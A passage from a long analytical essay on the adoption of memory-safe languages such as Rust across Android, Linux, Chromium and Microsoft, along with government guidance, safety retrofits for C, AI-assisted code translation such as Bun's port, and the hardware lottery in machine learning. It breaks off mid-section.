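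More Rust flaws have since been found in Binder, Android's message-passing driver. In December 2025, Greg Kroah-Hartman announced the first catalogued vulnerability in the Linux kernel's Rust code (gregkh, 2025). It was a data race in Binder, according to It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash*. The kernel project catalogued 159 flaws in C code the same day.

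In February 2026 Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026021667* (2026) listed a low-severity flaw in the Rust version of Binder, a read outside the bounds of a buffer. Vulners' *CVE-2026-43434* describes a more worrying flaw, in which Binder could use a region of memory that a program had closed and replaced. This allowed a local attacker to write to pages that should have been read-only. Adding all three flaws to the near-miss gives four in 5 million lines, or 0.8 per million. That is four times Vander Stoep's estimate but still very low, and a driver that works so closely with C is a hard test for Rust.

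### Faster reviews and fewer rollbacks

Google adopted Rust for security, but Vander Stoep reports that Rust also made programmers more productive. Rust changes spend about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and need about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of a similar size. For medium and large changes, Rust's rollback rate (how often the team withdraws a change it had accepted) is about a quarter of the C++ rate.

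The comparison is reasonably careful, since it covers only Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages, and groups changes by size. But it doesn't compare the same person making the same change in both languages. C++ changes on Android are more likely to alter old components that many others depend on, and such changes are easier to get wrong. Some of the fourfold difference may therefore come from the age of the surrounding code.

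Even a much smaller advantage would help explain why Rust kept spreading. Ada had mostly been an extra cost for Pentagon managers, whereas Rust let Android's programmers skip a sandbox and, if these figures are roughly right, spend less time fixing their own code.

In the first three quarters of 2025, Android's developers added slightly more net lines of Rust than of C++. This was about six years after the team changed its priorities and four and a half after it announced support for Rust. In the Linux kernel, Rust accounted for about an eighth of the growth in one release that year. Linux started later and the two measures differ, but the gap is large. Google could pay once for training and tools that benefited every team, while each Linux maintainer had to decide whether Rust was worth learning.

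This is a fairly strong case of steering. Phone buyers were not asking for Rust, and C++ was already fast enough. New code in Android's lower layers would probably still be written mainly in C++ if people worried about memory errors had not decided otherwise. The company's motive was partly financial, since it had to keep paying to fix those errors.

### Chromium's parsers

Google has made exceptions to its practice of leaving old code alone. In Chromium, it replaced the parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions. A parser turns a file into a form the rest of the program can use, and a browser's parsers read files from any website the user visits. Attackers can therefore reach any flaws in the old parsers, even if there are few per line. The Rule of 2 applies in Chromium too, so writing a parser in Rust also spares engineers from having to isolate it.

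Less is public about who made these decisions for Chromium than for Android, but Chromium's engineers had the same evidence. In May 2024 one of them shared the lifetime study on the project's memory-safety mailing list (danakj (2024), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*). Flaws in Chromium lasted 758 days on average, the shortest of any project in the study. Google replaced the parsers even though this made the argument for waiting stronger for Chromium than for almost any other project.

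It has since done the same for other small components that read untrusted data. The Pixel 10's modem software now includes a Rust parser for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, according to BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade*. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) describes how Google's security team also used AI to replace an old C library for GIF images with Rust code.

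### Microsoft's slower change

Microsoft had the same evidence as Google at least as early, and by 2019 it was arguing for a safer systems language. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business Azure, went further in September 2022, writing on Twitter, "It's time to halt starting any new projects in C/C++". Thurrott's *Russinovich* quotes the post, which recommended Rust wherever garbage collection was unsuitable. The post was advice to the whole industry, and Microsoft's programmers continued to use C++.

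David Weston, Microsoft's vice president for operating system security, said the company was investing around $10 million to make Rust a "1st class language" for its engineers, ITPro reports. In 2023, a test version of Windows 11 included Rust code in its kernel.

On September 10, 2026, Victor Ciura, an engineer on Microsoft's Rust tools team, announced that Rust had become a "Tier-1 language" inside the company, alongside C++, C# and TypeScript. He writes in the Rust Foundation's *Guest Post* that teams choosing Rust therefore get approved compilers, debugging tools and a supported way to release their products. Microsoft's engineers had connected Rust's compiler to the part of their C++ compiler that generates machine code, so both languages can now use the same security features and the same system for patching Windows while it runs. More than 100 of the company's repositories build with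 this version of the Rust compiler.

Ciura says that C++ "still dominates" at Microsoft and that many systems will combine the two languages for years. The company has no plan to rewrite Windows. According to Techzine's *Microsoft engineer says Windows isn't being rewritten to Rust with AI*, a December 2025 post by senior engineer Galen Hunt about replacing all of Microsoft's C and C++ caused some excitement, but he soon clarified that this was a research project on automated translation.

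It therefore took Microsoft about seven years to go from arguing publicly for a safer language to giving Rust the same internal support as C++. Android's team had most of its new code in memory-safe languages within about three years, helped by the Java it already used. Part of the difference is technical, since Microsoft had decades of Windows tools built around its own C++ compiler and had to make Rust work with them. Tier-one status also requires less of programmers than Android's policy does, because it makes Rust easier to choose without making C++ harder to choose. Microsoft has not published figures like Android's that would show how many teams have switched or whether their software has fewer flaws.

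## Government guidance without compulsion

Between November 2022 and June 2025, the US government published five main documents urging software makers to move to memory-safe languages, one of them jointly with allied countries. Unlike the Pentagon's Ada rule, none of the five was binding.

### What the agencies asked for

The National Security Agency (NSA, 2022) published the first document, which advised software developers and operators, on November 10, 2022. In a revised version, *Software Memory Safety* (2023), the agency "recommends using a memory safe language when possible" and advises organisations to "consider making a strategic shift" away from C and C++. The original version gave C#, Go, Java, Ruby, Rust and Swift as examples of safe languages, as quoted in ITPro's *US lawmakers are pushing for a shift to memory safe programming languages*. The revision added Ada, which the Pentagon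 had stopped requiring about 26 years earlier.

In December 2023, eight agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand wrote to company bosses instead. In CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), they urged "senior executives at every software manufacturer" to favour memory-safe languages and to publish a roadmap for eliminating memory flaws. The roadmap was to include:

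- phases of work with dates and outcomes
- a date after which the company would write new code only in a memory-safe language
- training for developers
- a plan for the C and C++ libraries the product relies on
- regular public updates
- a promise to label every catalogued flaw by type, so that outsiders could count the memory errors

The agencies wanted the chief executive or another business leader to sign it.

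The White House (2024) followed in February with a report "calling on the technical community" to prevent whole classes of flaws. It asked manufacturers to adopt memory-safe languages and researchers to find better ways to measure software security. The White House fact sheet *ONCD Rallies Industry, Academia, and Civil Society to Join Effort* (2024) conceded that a memory-safe language might not be feasible in "some distinct situations".

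The harshest wording came in October 2024, in CISA and the FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2024), a list for companies whose software supports critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The agencies called it "dangerous" to start a new product line in C or C++ when a memory-safe language was readily available. They also called it "dangerous" to have no published memory-safety roadmap for an existing C or C++ product by January 1, 2026, unless the company planned to stop supporting the product before 2030. But they wrote that "this document imposes no requirement". TechRepublic ran the headline *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026* (Crouse (2024)), although for existing products the agencies had asked only for a roadmap by then.

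The agencies received 78 public comments and revised the list in January 2025. CISA and FBI's revised *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) omits the date from the warning and keeps it only in the recommended action, as "by the end of 2025". The agencies also acknowledged that switching languages takes significant time and money. They made their advice on new products firmer, going from suggesting either a memory-safe language or protective hardware to recommending memory-safe languages outright.

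By June 2025 the tone was much milder. The NSA (2025) announced a joint guide with CISA that urged organisations "to consider whether adopting [memory-safe languages] is practical for their circumstances". The guide also covered ways to make other languages safer where switching was impractical. *US Pushes Software Developers to Embrace Memory Safe Languages* (Fozi, 2025) reports that Stuart Madnick, a professor at MIT, told Bloomberg that the speed of C and C++ matters less than it used to, but still matters for some defence technologies and AI models. The government itself may therefore buy some of the software that is hardest to move to memory-safe languages.

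### How advice could change behaviour

Government advice can influence suppliers through their customers. A hospital can't inspect the source code of the equipment it buys, but it can ask the supplier for a memory-safety roadmap, and a supplier without one has to explain why. This would partly solve the problem that customers don't pay for memory safety because they can't see it.

The federal government also had a binding purchasing rule, though it did not cover programming languages. A September 2022 memorandum barred agencies from using a producer's new software until they had a statement from the producer that it followed certain secure development practices, according to Wiley Rein's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate In Favor Of A Risk-Based Approach* (2026). Officials could in principle have added a question about memory safety to that statement.

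Lawyers thought that a customer suing over a break-in could cite an official warning that the maker's practice was dangerous as evidence of negligence. Livesay (2025) reports, in *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input*, that people in the industry viewed the bad-practices list as a possible first step towards making companies liable for insecure software. Raul, McInerney and Tirumala (2024), in *3 Cybersecurity Takeaways From White House Tech Report*, advised boards and chief executives to consider the administration's campaign. This pressure depends on companies believing that courts or Congress will eventually act.

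CISA also tried to use reputation. In May 2024 it launched the *Secure by Design Pledge*, a public pledge with seven security goals that more than 250 companies eventually signed. Companies choose "one or more vulnerability classes" to reduce, and memory errors are only one of the examples. The White House's *Technical Community Convenes to Accelerate Innovation on Memory Safe Technologies* (August 2024) overstated the pledge's scope by describing it as a call to eliminate memory flaws. A company could sign, work on flaws in its database queries and keep writing C++, so the number of signatures is poor evidence that companies changed languages.

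Guidance can also help engineers who already want to switch. To write the next component in Rust, they have to persuade a manager who will pay for the training and be held responsible for the delay. A warning from the NSA makes the proposal look less like personal taste and helps the manager defend the decision if the project runs late. The international guide encouraged companies to appoint internal champions of memory-safe languages and give them time for the work. Advice could plausibly matter in this way, but there is little public evidence of it.

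### The deadline nobody counted

CISA ran its part of the campaign through Secure by Design, a programme it created in April 2023. The agency wanted firmer commitments in the pledge, but executives pushed back, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In March 2025 BSA, a software trade group, asked the White House to "end the use of quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", without naming the programme.

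By then one of the programme's three senior advisers, Jack Cable, had left. The other two, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, announced their resignations in April 2025. CyberScoop's *Multiple top CISA officials behind ‘Secure by Design’ resign* reported "severe cuts to personnel and resources" at CISA under the Trump administration. In October 2026 the agency was still recovering from its job losses, according to Geller's *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (2026).

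The purchasing rules weakened too. In June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that cancelled large parts of President Biden's January order, including instructions for "more rigorous" checks on software suppliers. Trump's order kept some work on secure development at the government's standards institute. On January 23, 2026, the White House budget office withdrew the 2022 memorandum, arguing that it had put paperwork ahead of real investment in security. Wiley Rein notes that agencies may still ask for the old statement, or for a list of a product's components, but no longer have to.

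The date for publishing roadmaps had passed three weeks earlier. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many manufacturers met it, which weakens the reputational incentive to comply. Before he left, Cable told The Record that CISA planned to find an outside organisation to judge companies' progress on the pledge, and to build a website that would implicitly call out those making none. CISA did publish a page of companies' own reports, *Secure by Design Progress Reports*, but these cover all seven of the pledge's goals and only companies that signed. A proper count would have required a list of every manufacturer that sells C or C++ software for critical infrastructure, and someone to check whether each roadmap was more than a promise.

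The advocacy has continued. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* that CISA was still arguing in 2026 for eliminating recurring weaknesses at their source. Lord and Zabierek launched their own software safety organisation in November, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*.

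### Europe's binding alternative

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, sets binding security requirements for most software and connected devices sold in the EU, without regulating the choice of programming language. Manufacturers must assess each product's security risks, ship the product without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, and keep a list of its software components. They must also provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

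As adopted, the law takes effect in stages. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Most other duties start on December 11, 2027. Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is largely exempt.

The Act does not require a memory-safe language or forbid C. A company may still sell a C++ program that contains an error like the stale session pointer, provided nobody has found the error yet. It can also meet its obligations with more testing or sandboxes. But it will have to pay for years of repairs and report attacks to the authorities. More of the cost of a memory flaw will therefore fall on the people who chose the language, which might persuade some of them to choose a memory-safe one.

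This approach avoids one of the Pentagon's difficulties, since regulators don't have to decide which language suits a simulator or a disk driver. It also makes the effect on languages less certain. It is too early to look for that effect, because the main duties are still a year away.

### What the guidance added

The order of events is awkward for anyone who credits the American guidance with starting the move to memory-safe languages:

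| Date | Adoption | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Rust 1.0 | |
| About 2019 | Android's team begins to favour memory-safe languages | |
| April 2021 | Android supports Rust | |
| September 2022 | Russinovich of Microsoft calls for no new C or C++ projects | |
| November 2022 | | NSA advice |
| December 2022 | Linux accepts Rust as an experiment | |
| December 2023 | | Roadmap guide from CISA and its partners |
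| February 2024 | | White House report |
| October 2024 | | CISA and FBI list |
| June 2025 | | Joint guide from the NSA and CISA |
| December 2025 | Linux makes Rust permanent | |
| September 2026 | Microsoft gives Rust the same internal status as C++ | |

Android's memory flaws were already falling sharply when the NSA first gave its advice. The agencies took much of their evidence from the companies they were advising. The NSA cited Microsoft's and Google's 70% figures and acknowledged that industry, universities and government had already "begun initiatives" to change programming habits. In the international guide, the agencies thanked Microsoft for its contributions and mentioned that the developers of Android, Windows and Linux were paying attention to Rust. The adoption milestones after 2022 came from projects that began before the guidance appeared.

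The best argument for the guidance is that it could help companies without Google's resources. A maker of factory controllers probably couldn't study the flaws in its own software and work out, as Google could, that new code mattered most. But after December 2023 it could copy a plan that eight security agencies had endorsed. The plan's most important item, a date after which all new code would be memory-safe, was a stricter version of what Android's team was already doing.

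Guidance may also have changed what people expected. Arthur's model omits expectations, but real companies and students try to guess what others will do. The agencies observed that universities teach the skills students think employers want, and they urged companies to tell universities that they needed programmers trained in memory safety. If enough people expect such jobs, more of them will learn the languages, and companies will find it easier to hire. Backing from five governments could make that expectation more credible at little cost.

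The White House report also inspired a workshop of scientists and engineers in Seattle in July 2024. That month, the budget office told agencies to prioritise memory-safe languages, among other measures, in their 2026 budgets. Officials also cited three programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one of which aims to translate C into Rust automatically. But they described the programmes only as "aligned with" the report, which does not mean the report led to them.

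The guidance probably brought forward some decisions in companies where engineers already wanted to switch. There is no good evidence that it made a memory-safe language dominant anywhere. Testing this would require data on what share of new code ordinary suppliers wrote in memory-safe languages before and after 2022, and whether suppliers that faced questions from customers changed faster.

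## Making old C code safer, and rewriting it with AI

A supplier that follows all the official guidance still has its old C and C++ code. Google left most of Android's old code alone because the flaws in it were becoming rarer, but many organisations have no such record for theirs. Engineers have tried to make old code cheaper to secure, either by adding protection to programs that stay in C and C++ or by using AI to translate them into Rust.

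### Fil-C and the plan for Zig

Fil-C is a compiler for ordinary C and C++ that adds a check to every memory access. Filip Pizlo, who had worked on the run-time systems of Java and JavaScript, began it in 2023. In Fil-C, a pointer has two parts. One is a normal address, which the program can change freely. The other, called a capability, records which object the pointer may access, and Fil-C keeps it where the program can't reach it. If the program tries to access an address outside that object's bounds, it stops with an error message.

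This defeats the attack on the stale session pointer. When the program calls `free(s)`, Fil-C sets the session's upper bound equal to its lower bound, so no address is within bounds. A garbage collector prevents the memory from being reused until no pointer to it remains, so `msg` has to go somewhere else. The last line of the example then stops the program.

Fil-C does not catch the "Alexandra" overflow. Her name and the `is_admin` field belong to the same 12-byte structure, and a pointer to the name carries the bounds of the whole structure. Her nine letters and the closing zero take up only 10 bytes, so the write stays within bounds and still makes her an administrator. A name of 12 letters or more would stop the program. Users of a Zig language forum worked through a nearly identical case in *Purely Technical Discussion*, and one of them argued that Fil-C should use a term other than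 memory safety. That criticism seems fair for this kind of error, which Java and safe Rust prevent.

An early version of Fil-C made programs 200 times slower. *InvisiCaps*, the project's design document, now puts the slowdown at about four times "in the bad cases", while Alden (2025), in *Fil-C*, reports that figure for most programs. Alden also compiled Bash, a program that runs typed commands, with Fil-C and noticed no difference in everyday use, because Bash spends most of its time waiting for other programs. Structures that contain pointers take up twice as much memory. All of a program's libraries must also be compiled with Fil-C, because the resulting code can't link with ordinary C or Rust.

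By July 2026, Fil-C had reached version 0.681 and could run the standard version of Python, the remote-login program OpenSSH and the Emacs editor with few or no changes to their code. The Linux kernel still needs an ordinary compiler.

Zig is a newer systems language that, like C, leaves the programmer to free memory. In 2026 its creator, Andrew Kelley, proposed an optional mode inspired by Fil-C, which would cover a Zig program and all the C and C++ libraries it uses. He expects programs to take one to six times as long to run in this mode. The proposal's title calls it "actually memory safe (unlike Rust)", according to *New Proposal by Andrew*, a discussion on the Zig forum. When someone there asked whether Fil-C had been adopted in a meaningful way, the first person to answer couldn't think of a popular example.

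The comparison with Rust refers to its `unsafe` blocks, which have no equivalent in Fil-C. In *Memory Safety Absolutists*, Sarnacki (2026) replies that the two suit different programs, since software that can't tolerate a garbage collector is often written in Rust. He would like to see people release Fil-C versions of C programs that can tolerate the overhead. But he points out that each memory flaw then becomes a crash, which somebody still has to fix and which an attacker may be able to trigger.

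### The C++ committee's choice

The committee that standardizes C++ had two proposals for making the language safer. Safe C++, by Sean Baxter, would have let programmers mark parts of a program as safe, and the compiler would have enforced ownership and borrowing rules like Rust's in those parts. Existing code would have worked as before. The other proposal was a set of "profiles", which Bjarne Stroustrup, the creator of C++, describes in *Profiles are essential* (2025) as a way of offering guarantees by restricting features the language already has. For example, one profile might forbid pointer arithmetic.

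The members preferred profiles. Slashdot quotes Erich Keane, a co-chair of the working group, as saying that 20 of the 45 people who voted encouraged Baxter's work and 30 encouraged profiles, with 6 neutral. Whole Tomato, which sells tools for C++ programmers, breaks this down as 19 for profiles alone, 9 for Safe C++ alone and 11 for both. So the vote did not reject Safe C++ outright, and Keane said Baxter was welcome to continue. Techzine's *C++ opts for Profiles and leaves Safe C++ behind* reported that Baxter stopped anyway.

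Stroustrup wanted the committee to act quickly, partly because of "unprecedented, serious attacks on C++", as he wrote in February 2025. That was a month after CISA and the FBI revised their list of bad practices, so official criticism may have worried C++'s leaders more than it changed what suppliers wrote. But in January 2026 Stroustrup and five colleagues were still complaining of "a stream of uncoordinated proposals" (Vandevoorde, Garland and colleagues, 2026, *Profiles and Safety*). The committee finalized the next standard, C++26, on March 28 without profiles, and work on them moved to C++29, according to wrocpp, a C++ community site.

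C++26 does include a hardened standard library, which checks bounds in common operations such as reading an item from a list. Google reported in 2024 that similar checks had slowed its services by an average of only 0.3%. But the checks protect only code that uses the library's containers, and they do little about stale pointers. A C++ programmer who wants the compiler to rule out stale pointers will have to wait until about 2029, and perhaps longer, or learn Rust. By choosing the proposal that required less of existing programmers, the committee may have made Rust more attractive to other programmers.

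### Checks in the processor

Hardware can do some of the same checks faster. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, makes each pointer 128 bits long, twice the usual size, so it can hold the bounds of the object it points to along with the address. The processor blocks any access outside those bounds and detects attempts to forge a pointer. Programs that assume a pointer is 64 bits long need changes.

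Stale pointers are harder for CHERI, because a pointer keeps its bounds after the program frees the memory. An earlier system, Cornucopia, sets freed memory aside until it has searched for old pointers and cancelled them. *PICASSO* (2026) gives pointers a "colour" linked to their allocation, so that the system can cancel many of them together and search less often. On a standard set of benchmark programs, it added about 5% to running time and 8% to memory use, compared with 11% and 34% for Cornucopia. The worst case for memory was 80%. These overheads are small compared with Fil-C's, but the system requires a CHERI processor, which few people have.

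Memory tagging is easier to buy. In Arm's version, the processor labels each small block of memory with one of 16 tags and stores a matching tag in the pointer. Freeing the session would change the tag on its memory, so the stale pointer would usually no longer match, though with random tags it still would one time in 16. An attacker who could keep trying after each crash would have about an even chance of getting through within 11 attempts (1 − (15/16)^11 ≈ 0.51), although the repeated crashes might attract attention. Apple announced in September 2025 that it had turned on a form of memory tagging by default in the iPhone 17, for the kernel and more than 70 other system processes. Apple controls both the chip and the operating system, so it did not have to persuade anyone else to support it.

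Software can now come closer to the hardware's overhead than Fil-C does. *PTSan* (Davis, Lahtinen and Gordon, 2026) describes a compiler addition that stores an object's number in 16 unused bits of each pointer and looks up the object's bounds in a small table. It made benchmark programs 57% slower and used 1.4% more memory. On seven real server and security programs, including the database PostgreSQL, the slowdown ranged from almost nothing to 44%. PTSan can track only about 65,000 objects at a time, a limit that 7 of the 17 benchmark programs exceeded. It can also miss a stale pointer because it reuses the numbers, and, like Fil-C, it would let Alexandra through.

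### Do retrofits replace a new language or delay it?

In Arthur's model, anything that improves the incumbent makes new users less likely to choose an alternative. Kožar (2026), in *I want extern "fil-c"*, expects that making C safer would instead encourage programmers to replace some of it. Rust programmers who call a C library now have to trust its code, but the code is fast, so they are in no hurry to replace it. If Rust could call C compiled with Fil-C, the old library would be safe but slow. Programmers would then have a reason to rewrite the parts where speed mattered, and could leave the rest in C.

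Nobody has built this connection, and the incentive would work only on teams that had already given up the fast, unsafe version. Still, Kožar is probably right that safe C and Rust compete less than forum arguments suggest. A company that can accept Fil-C's slowdown could write its new code in Go or Java, while one that can't still needs Rust or better hardware. All these retrofits also find errors while the program is running, often when a customer is using it, whereas Rust's compiler finds many of them before release.

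Retrofits therefore look more likely to delay the replacement of old C than to change what people should use for new code. Cheap, widely available CHERI processors might change that, but persuading chip makers to alter their designs is also a steering problem. Someone who wants fewer successful attacks, rather than more Rust, should still prefer protecting an old library this year to replacing it in ten years. AI researchers who add safety methods to existing models have made a similar choice.

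### How an AI translator checks its work

Galen Hunt's post about replacing all of Microsoft's C and C++ was a job advertisement for his research project on automated translation. It set a deadline of 2030 and a guiding target of one million lines of code per engineer per month.

The target sounded absurd to many programmers, and they had some reason to doubt it. That April, Khatry and colleagues had published *CRUST-Bench*, a test in which AI models translated 100 C projects into safe Rust. On the first attempt, the best model's translations compiled and passed the tests for only 15 projects.

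Getting the translated Rust to behave like the old program is harder than getting it to compile. Translators usually check the behavior by running the old program's tests on the new one. They can add differential fuzzing, as Google's security team did when it replaced a GIF library. This means feeding both versions the same automatically generated inputs and comparing the outputs. A second AI model can also compare the two pieces of code.

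None of these checks proves that the programs are equivalent. Tests cover the cases somebody thought of, and fuzzing covers the inputs the tool happened to try. The programs also shouldn't match exactly, because the Rust version should stop where the C version overflows a buffer.

### Bun's 11 days

The most striking port so far was from Zig rather than C. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, and its developers kept having to fix memory leaks and uses of freed memory, partly because Bun combines JavaScript's garbage collection with manually managed memory. The AI company Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, and he merged the result after 11 days (Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*).

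He first spent about three hours working with the model on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. The model then worked out how long each piece of data had to last, and translated three files as a trial before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. At least two other copies reviewed the work of each copy that wrote code. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

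One of them found Rust code that compiled but would have freed a block of memory while a C library was still using it. The library would then have freed the block again. Rust's compiler can't check what a C library does with a pointer, so it misses this kind of mistake.

The first full translation did not compile. Fixing around 1,600 compiler errors took about 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* The models then worked through Bun's test suite until every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. The Linux suite alone had more than 60,000 tests, with about 1.4 million individual checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so they worked on the new version without translation.

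The port still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For instance, Zig's `assert` always evaluates the expression inside it, but the Rust compiler leaves `debug_assert!` out of the released program, and in one place this removed a line the program needed.

In another case, the port carried over an old off-by-one error, and a storage limit that was too small made it possible to trigger. The Rust version stopped instead of writing past the end of the array, as Bun's Zig code would have done on Mac and Linux, where it had run without bounds checks.

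Sumner lists 128 bugs that the new version fixes. After 2,000 builds of a sample project in one process, for example, the old version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB. About 27,000 of the 780,000 lines of Rust are inside `unsafe` blocks, mostly single lines that deal with C or C++, and Bun still relies on large C++ libraries. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has used the port since June 17, which Willison (2026) confirmed by inspecting his own copy. By July 19, Bun had released the port to everyone else only as a preview.

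At a rate of 535,496 lines in 11 days, one person supervising Claude would get through a million lines in about three weeks, faster than Hunt's target, not counting the weeks of security review and repair that followed. The models' work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents a line. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year, but says Bun would never have spent that year and would have kept fixing the bugs one by one.

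Few old C libraries have tests comparable to Bun's, or a founder who knows the code and can watch the work for 11 days. Where those conditions hold, a port like Bun's removes much of the lock-in Arthur described, because an early choice of language no longer commits a project for decades. A programmer quoted by Willison concluded that "Rust is expendable" too, since Bun could move to another language in a week or two. Easy translation would help a campaign to replace C, but the campaigners could no longer rely on lock-in to keep projects in the safer language afterwards.

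### The Great Refactor

Bradley and Sastry's *The Great Refactor*, published in August 2025 by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes applying this kind of translation to the open-source libraries that much other software depends on. A non-profit organisation with a limited life and a staff of several dozen would move 100 million lines of code to Rust before 2030, for about $100 million. In the summary, Bradley and Sastry ask the US government for the whole sum. In the detailed recommendations, they ask it for $50–75 million over five years and expect technology companies to contribute 30–40% of the total.

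The organisation would pick libraries that many programs rely on, with few maintainers and enough tests to check a translation, starting with code such as parsers and network protocols. DARPA's TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) programme already pays researchers to develop better translation methods, using both AI and older techniques. The Great Refactor would use the best methods available and focus on getting people to use the results. This focus is sensible, given that curl's developers dropped a working Rust component because hardly anyone wanted it.

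The budget comes to a dollar a line. At Bun's price, the AI work would take about $31 million of it and leave the rest for people, so the plan looks more affordable than it did in 2025. The estimate of its benefits is shakier. IFP expects savings of about $2 billion, from assumptions that an exploited flaw costs $4.8 million, that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, that fixing a flaw costs $3,000 and that 70% of flaws are memory errors. It doesn't state how many flaws it expects to find, but one per thousand lines gives roughly the right answer:

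```
Cost per flaw:   0.5% x $4.8 million + $3,000 = $27,000
Memory flaws:    100 million lines / 1,000 x 70% = 70,000
Savings:         70,000 x $27,000 = $1.9 billion
```

That is about the density of flaws Google found in the most dangerous parts of Android. If the average library had a tenth as many, the savings would be $190 million, which would still cover the cost but leave a much smaller margin for libraries that nobody adopts.

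### What a rewrite can lose

Joel Spolsky, a software entrepreneur, made programmers' standard objection to projects like this in a well-known 2000 essay, *Things You Should Never Do*, about Netscape's decision to rewrite its browser from scratch. Netscape went almost three years without a major release. Spolsky argued that old code looks messy because it is full of small fixes for problems that took a long time to find, and that a team loses those fixes when it throws the code away.

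Ubuntu had a mild version of this experience in October 2025, when it replaced the GNU project's basic command-line utilities, which had been in use for decades, with new ones written in Rust. These utilities do things like copy files and show the date. Soon afterwards, a bug in the new `date` command stopped some machines from checking automatically for software updates. A security audit of the Rust utilities found no memory errors, as Rust's advocates had promised, but it did find 113 other issues.

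The objection is weaker for Bun. The developers of the Rust utilities wrote them from scratch, aiming to match the GNU programs' behaviour, whereas Sumner had Claude follow the Zig code closely, including its odd lines. A close translation keeps most of the old fixes, along with old mistakes such as the off-by-one error. It also keeps a design that suited another language, and Bun's developers plan to spend time making the code look more like normal Rust. IFP wants its organisation to improve a library's design while translating it, which would produce better code but give less protection against losing old fixes.

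### When AI finds the flaws

AI also makes it more dangerous to keep using unprotected C. Davis and colleagues write that AI agents already make known flaws faster and cheaper to exploit, and have begun to find and exploit flaws that nobody has patched. IFP points out that many small open-source libraries depend on a handful of volunteers, who have to understand a subtle flaw before they can fix it.

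Bun's developers use AI for repairs as well. A fuzzing tool tests Bun's parsers around the clock and passes the bugs it finds to Claude, which proposes fixes for a person to review. According to Sumner, the tool had run the parsers 100 billion times by July 2026, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. A volunteer who maintains one small library may lack both the money for such a system and the time to review its fixes.

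This complicates Google's case for leaving old code alone, which assumes that people keep fixing the flaws they find. If maintainers can fix flaws as fast as AI finds them, old C will improve faster than Google assumed, leaving less reason to replace it. If they fall behind, attackers with similar tools can find the same flaws before maintainers fix them.

Retrofits and translation would be more attractive in that case, because they deal with many memory errors at once, including those nobody has found. They do nothing about other kinds of flaw. The same few maintainers would also have to review an entire translated library in a language they may not know, though only once.

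## What holds the present ML paradigm in place

C has lasted partly because so much working code depends on it. Less depends on existing machine learning models, since companies train new ones every few months and retire the old ones. Even so, nearly every leading AI system of the past decade has been a neural network that learned by gradient descent. The paradigm works well, and a great deal of hardware, software and money has built up around it.

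### Hooker's hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. By 1989 researchers had most of the ingredients, including backpropagation, the calculation that gradient descent relies on, but most of the field did not take deep networks seriously until the 2010s.

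The computers of the time were poorly suited to training neural networks, which consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. This requires millions of small, independent calculations. An ordinary processor (CPU) works through its instructions more or less in order and waits for data to arrive from memory. Graphics processors (GPUs), which chipmakers had developed for video games and animation, do many simple calculations at once. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same job with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

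Software also favoured other approaches. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers programmed in Lisp or Prolog, which suited systems built from logical rules. Several of the specialised AI computers of the 1980s, such as the Connection Machine, also suited these systems.

This history shows that neural networks needed suitable chips, but they also needed data. Researchers in 2012 had ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Nobody steered this outcome, because video game players paid for the development of GPUs.

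The hardware lottery may now put newer ideas at a disadvantage. Capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognising images, were meant to handle rotated objects better. They run reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, which are built for matrix multiplication. Capsule networks still learn by gradient descent, so a design can be poorly suited to existing hardware even if it changes only the architecture.

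A large donor who wanted a different paradigm could afford to develop a new chip for it, which Hooker estimated takes $30–80 million and two to three years of work. But the chip would also need customers. The company behind the Connection Machine went bankrupt after its initial funding from DARPA ran out. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build it.

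### From chips to software, money and evidence

Transformers suit GPUs particularly well. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates three lists of numbers for each one: a query, a key and a value. Attention, the operation that lets tokens draw on each other, combines them like this:

```
attention = softmax(Q × Kᵀ / √d) × V
```

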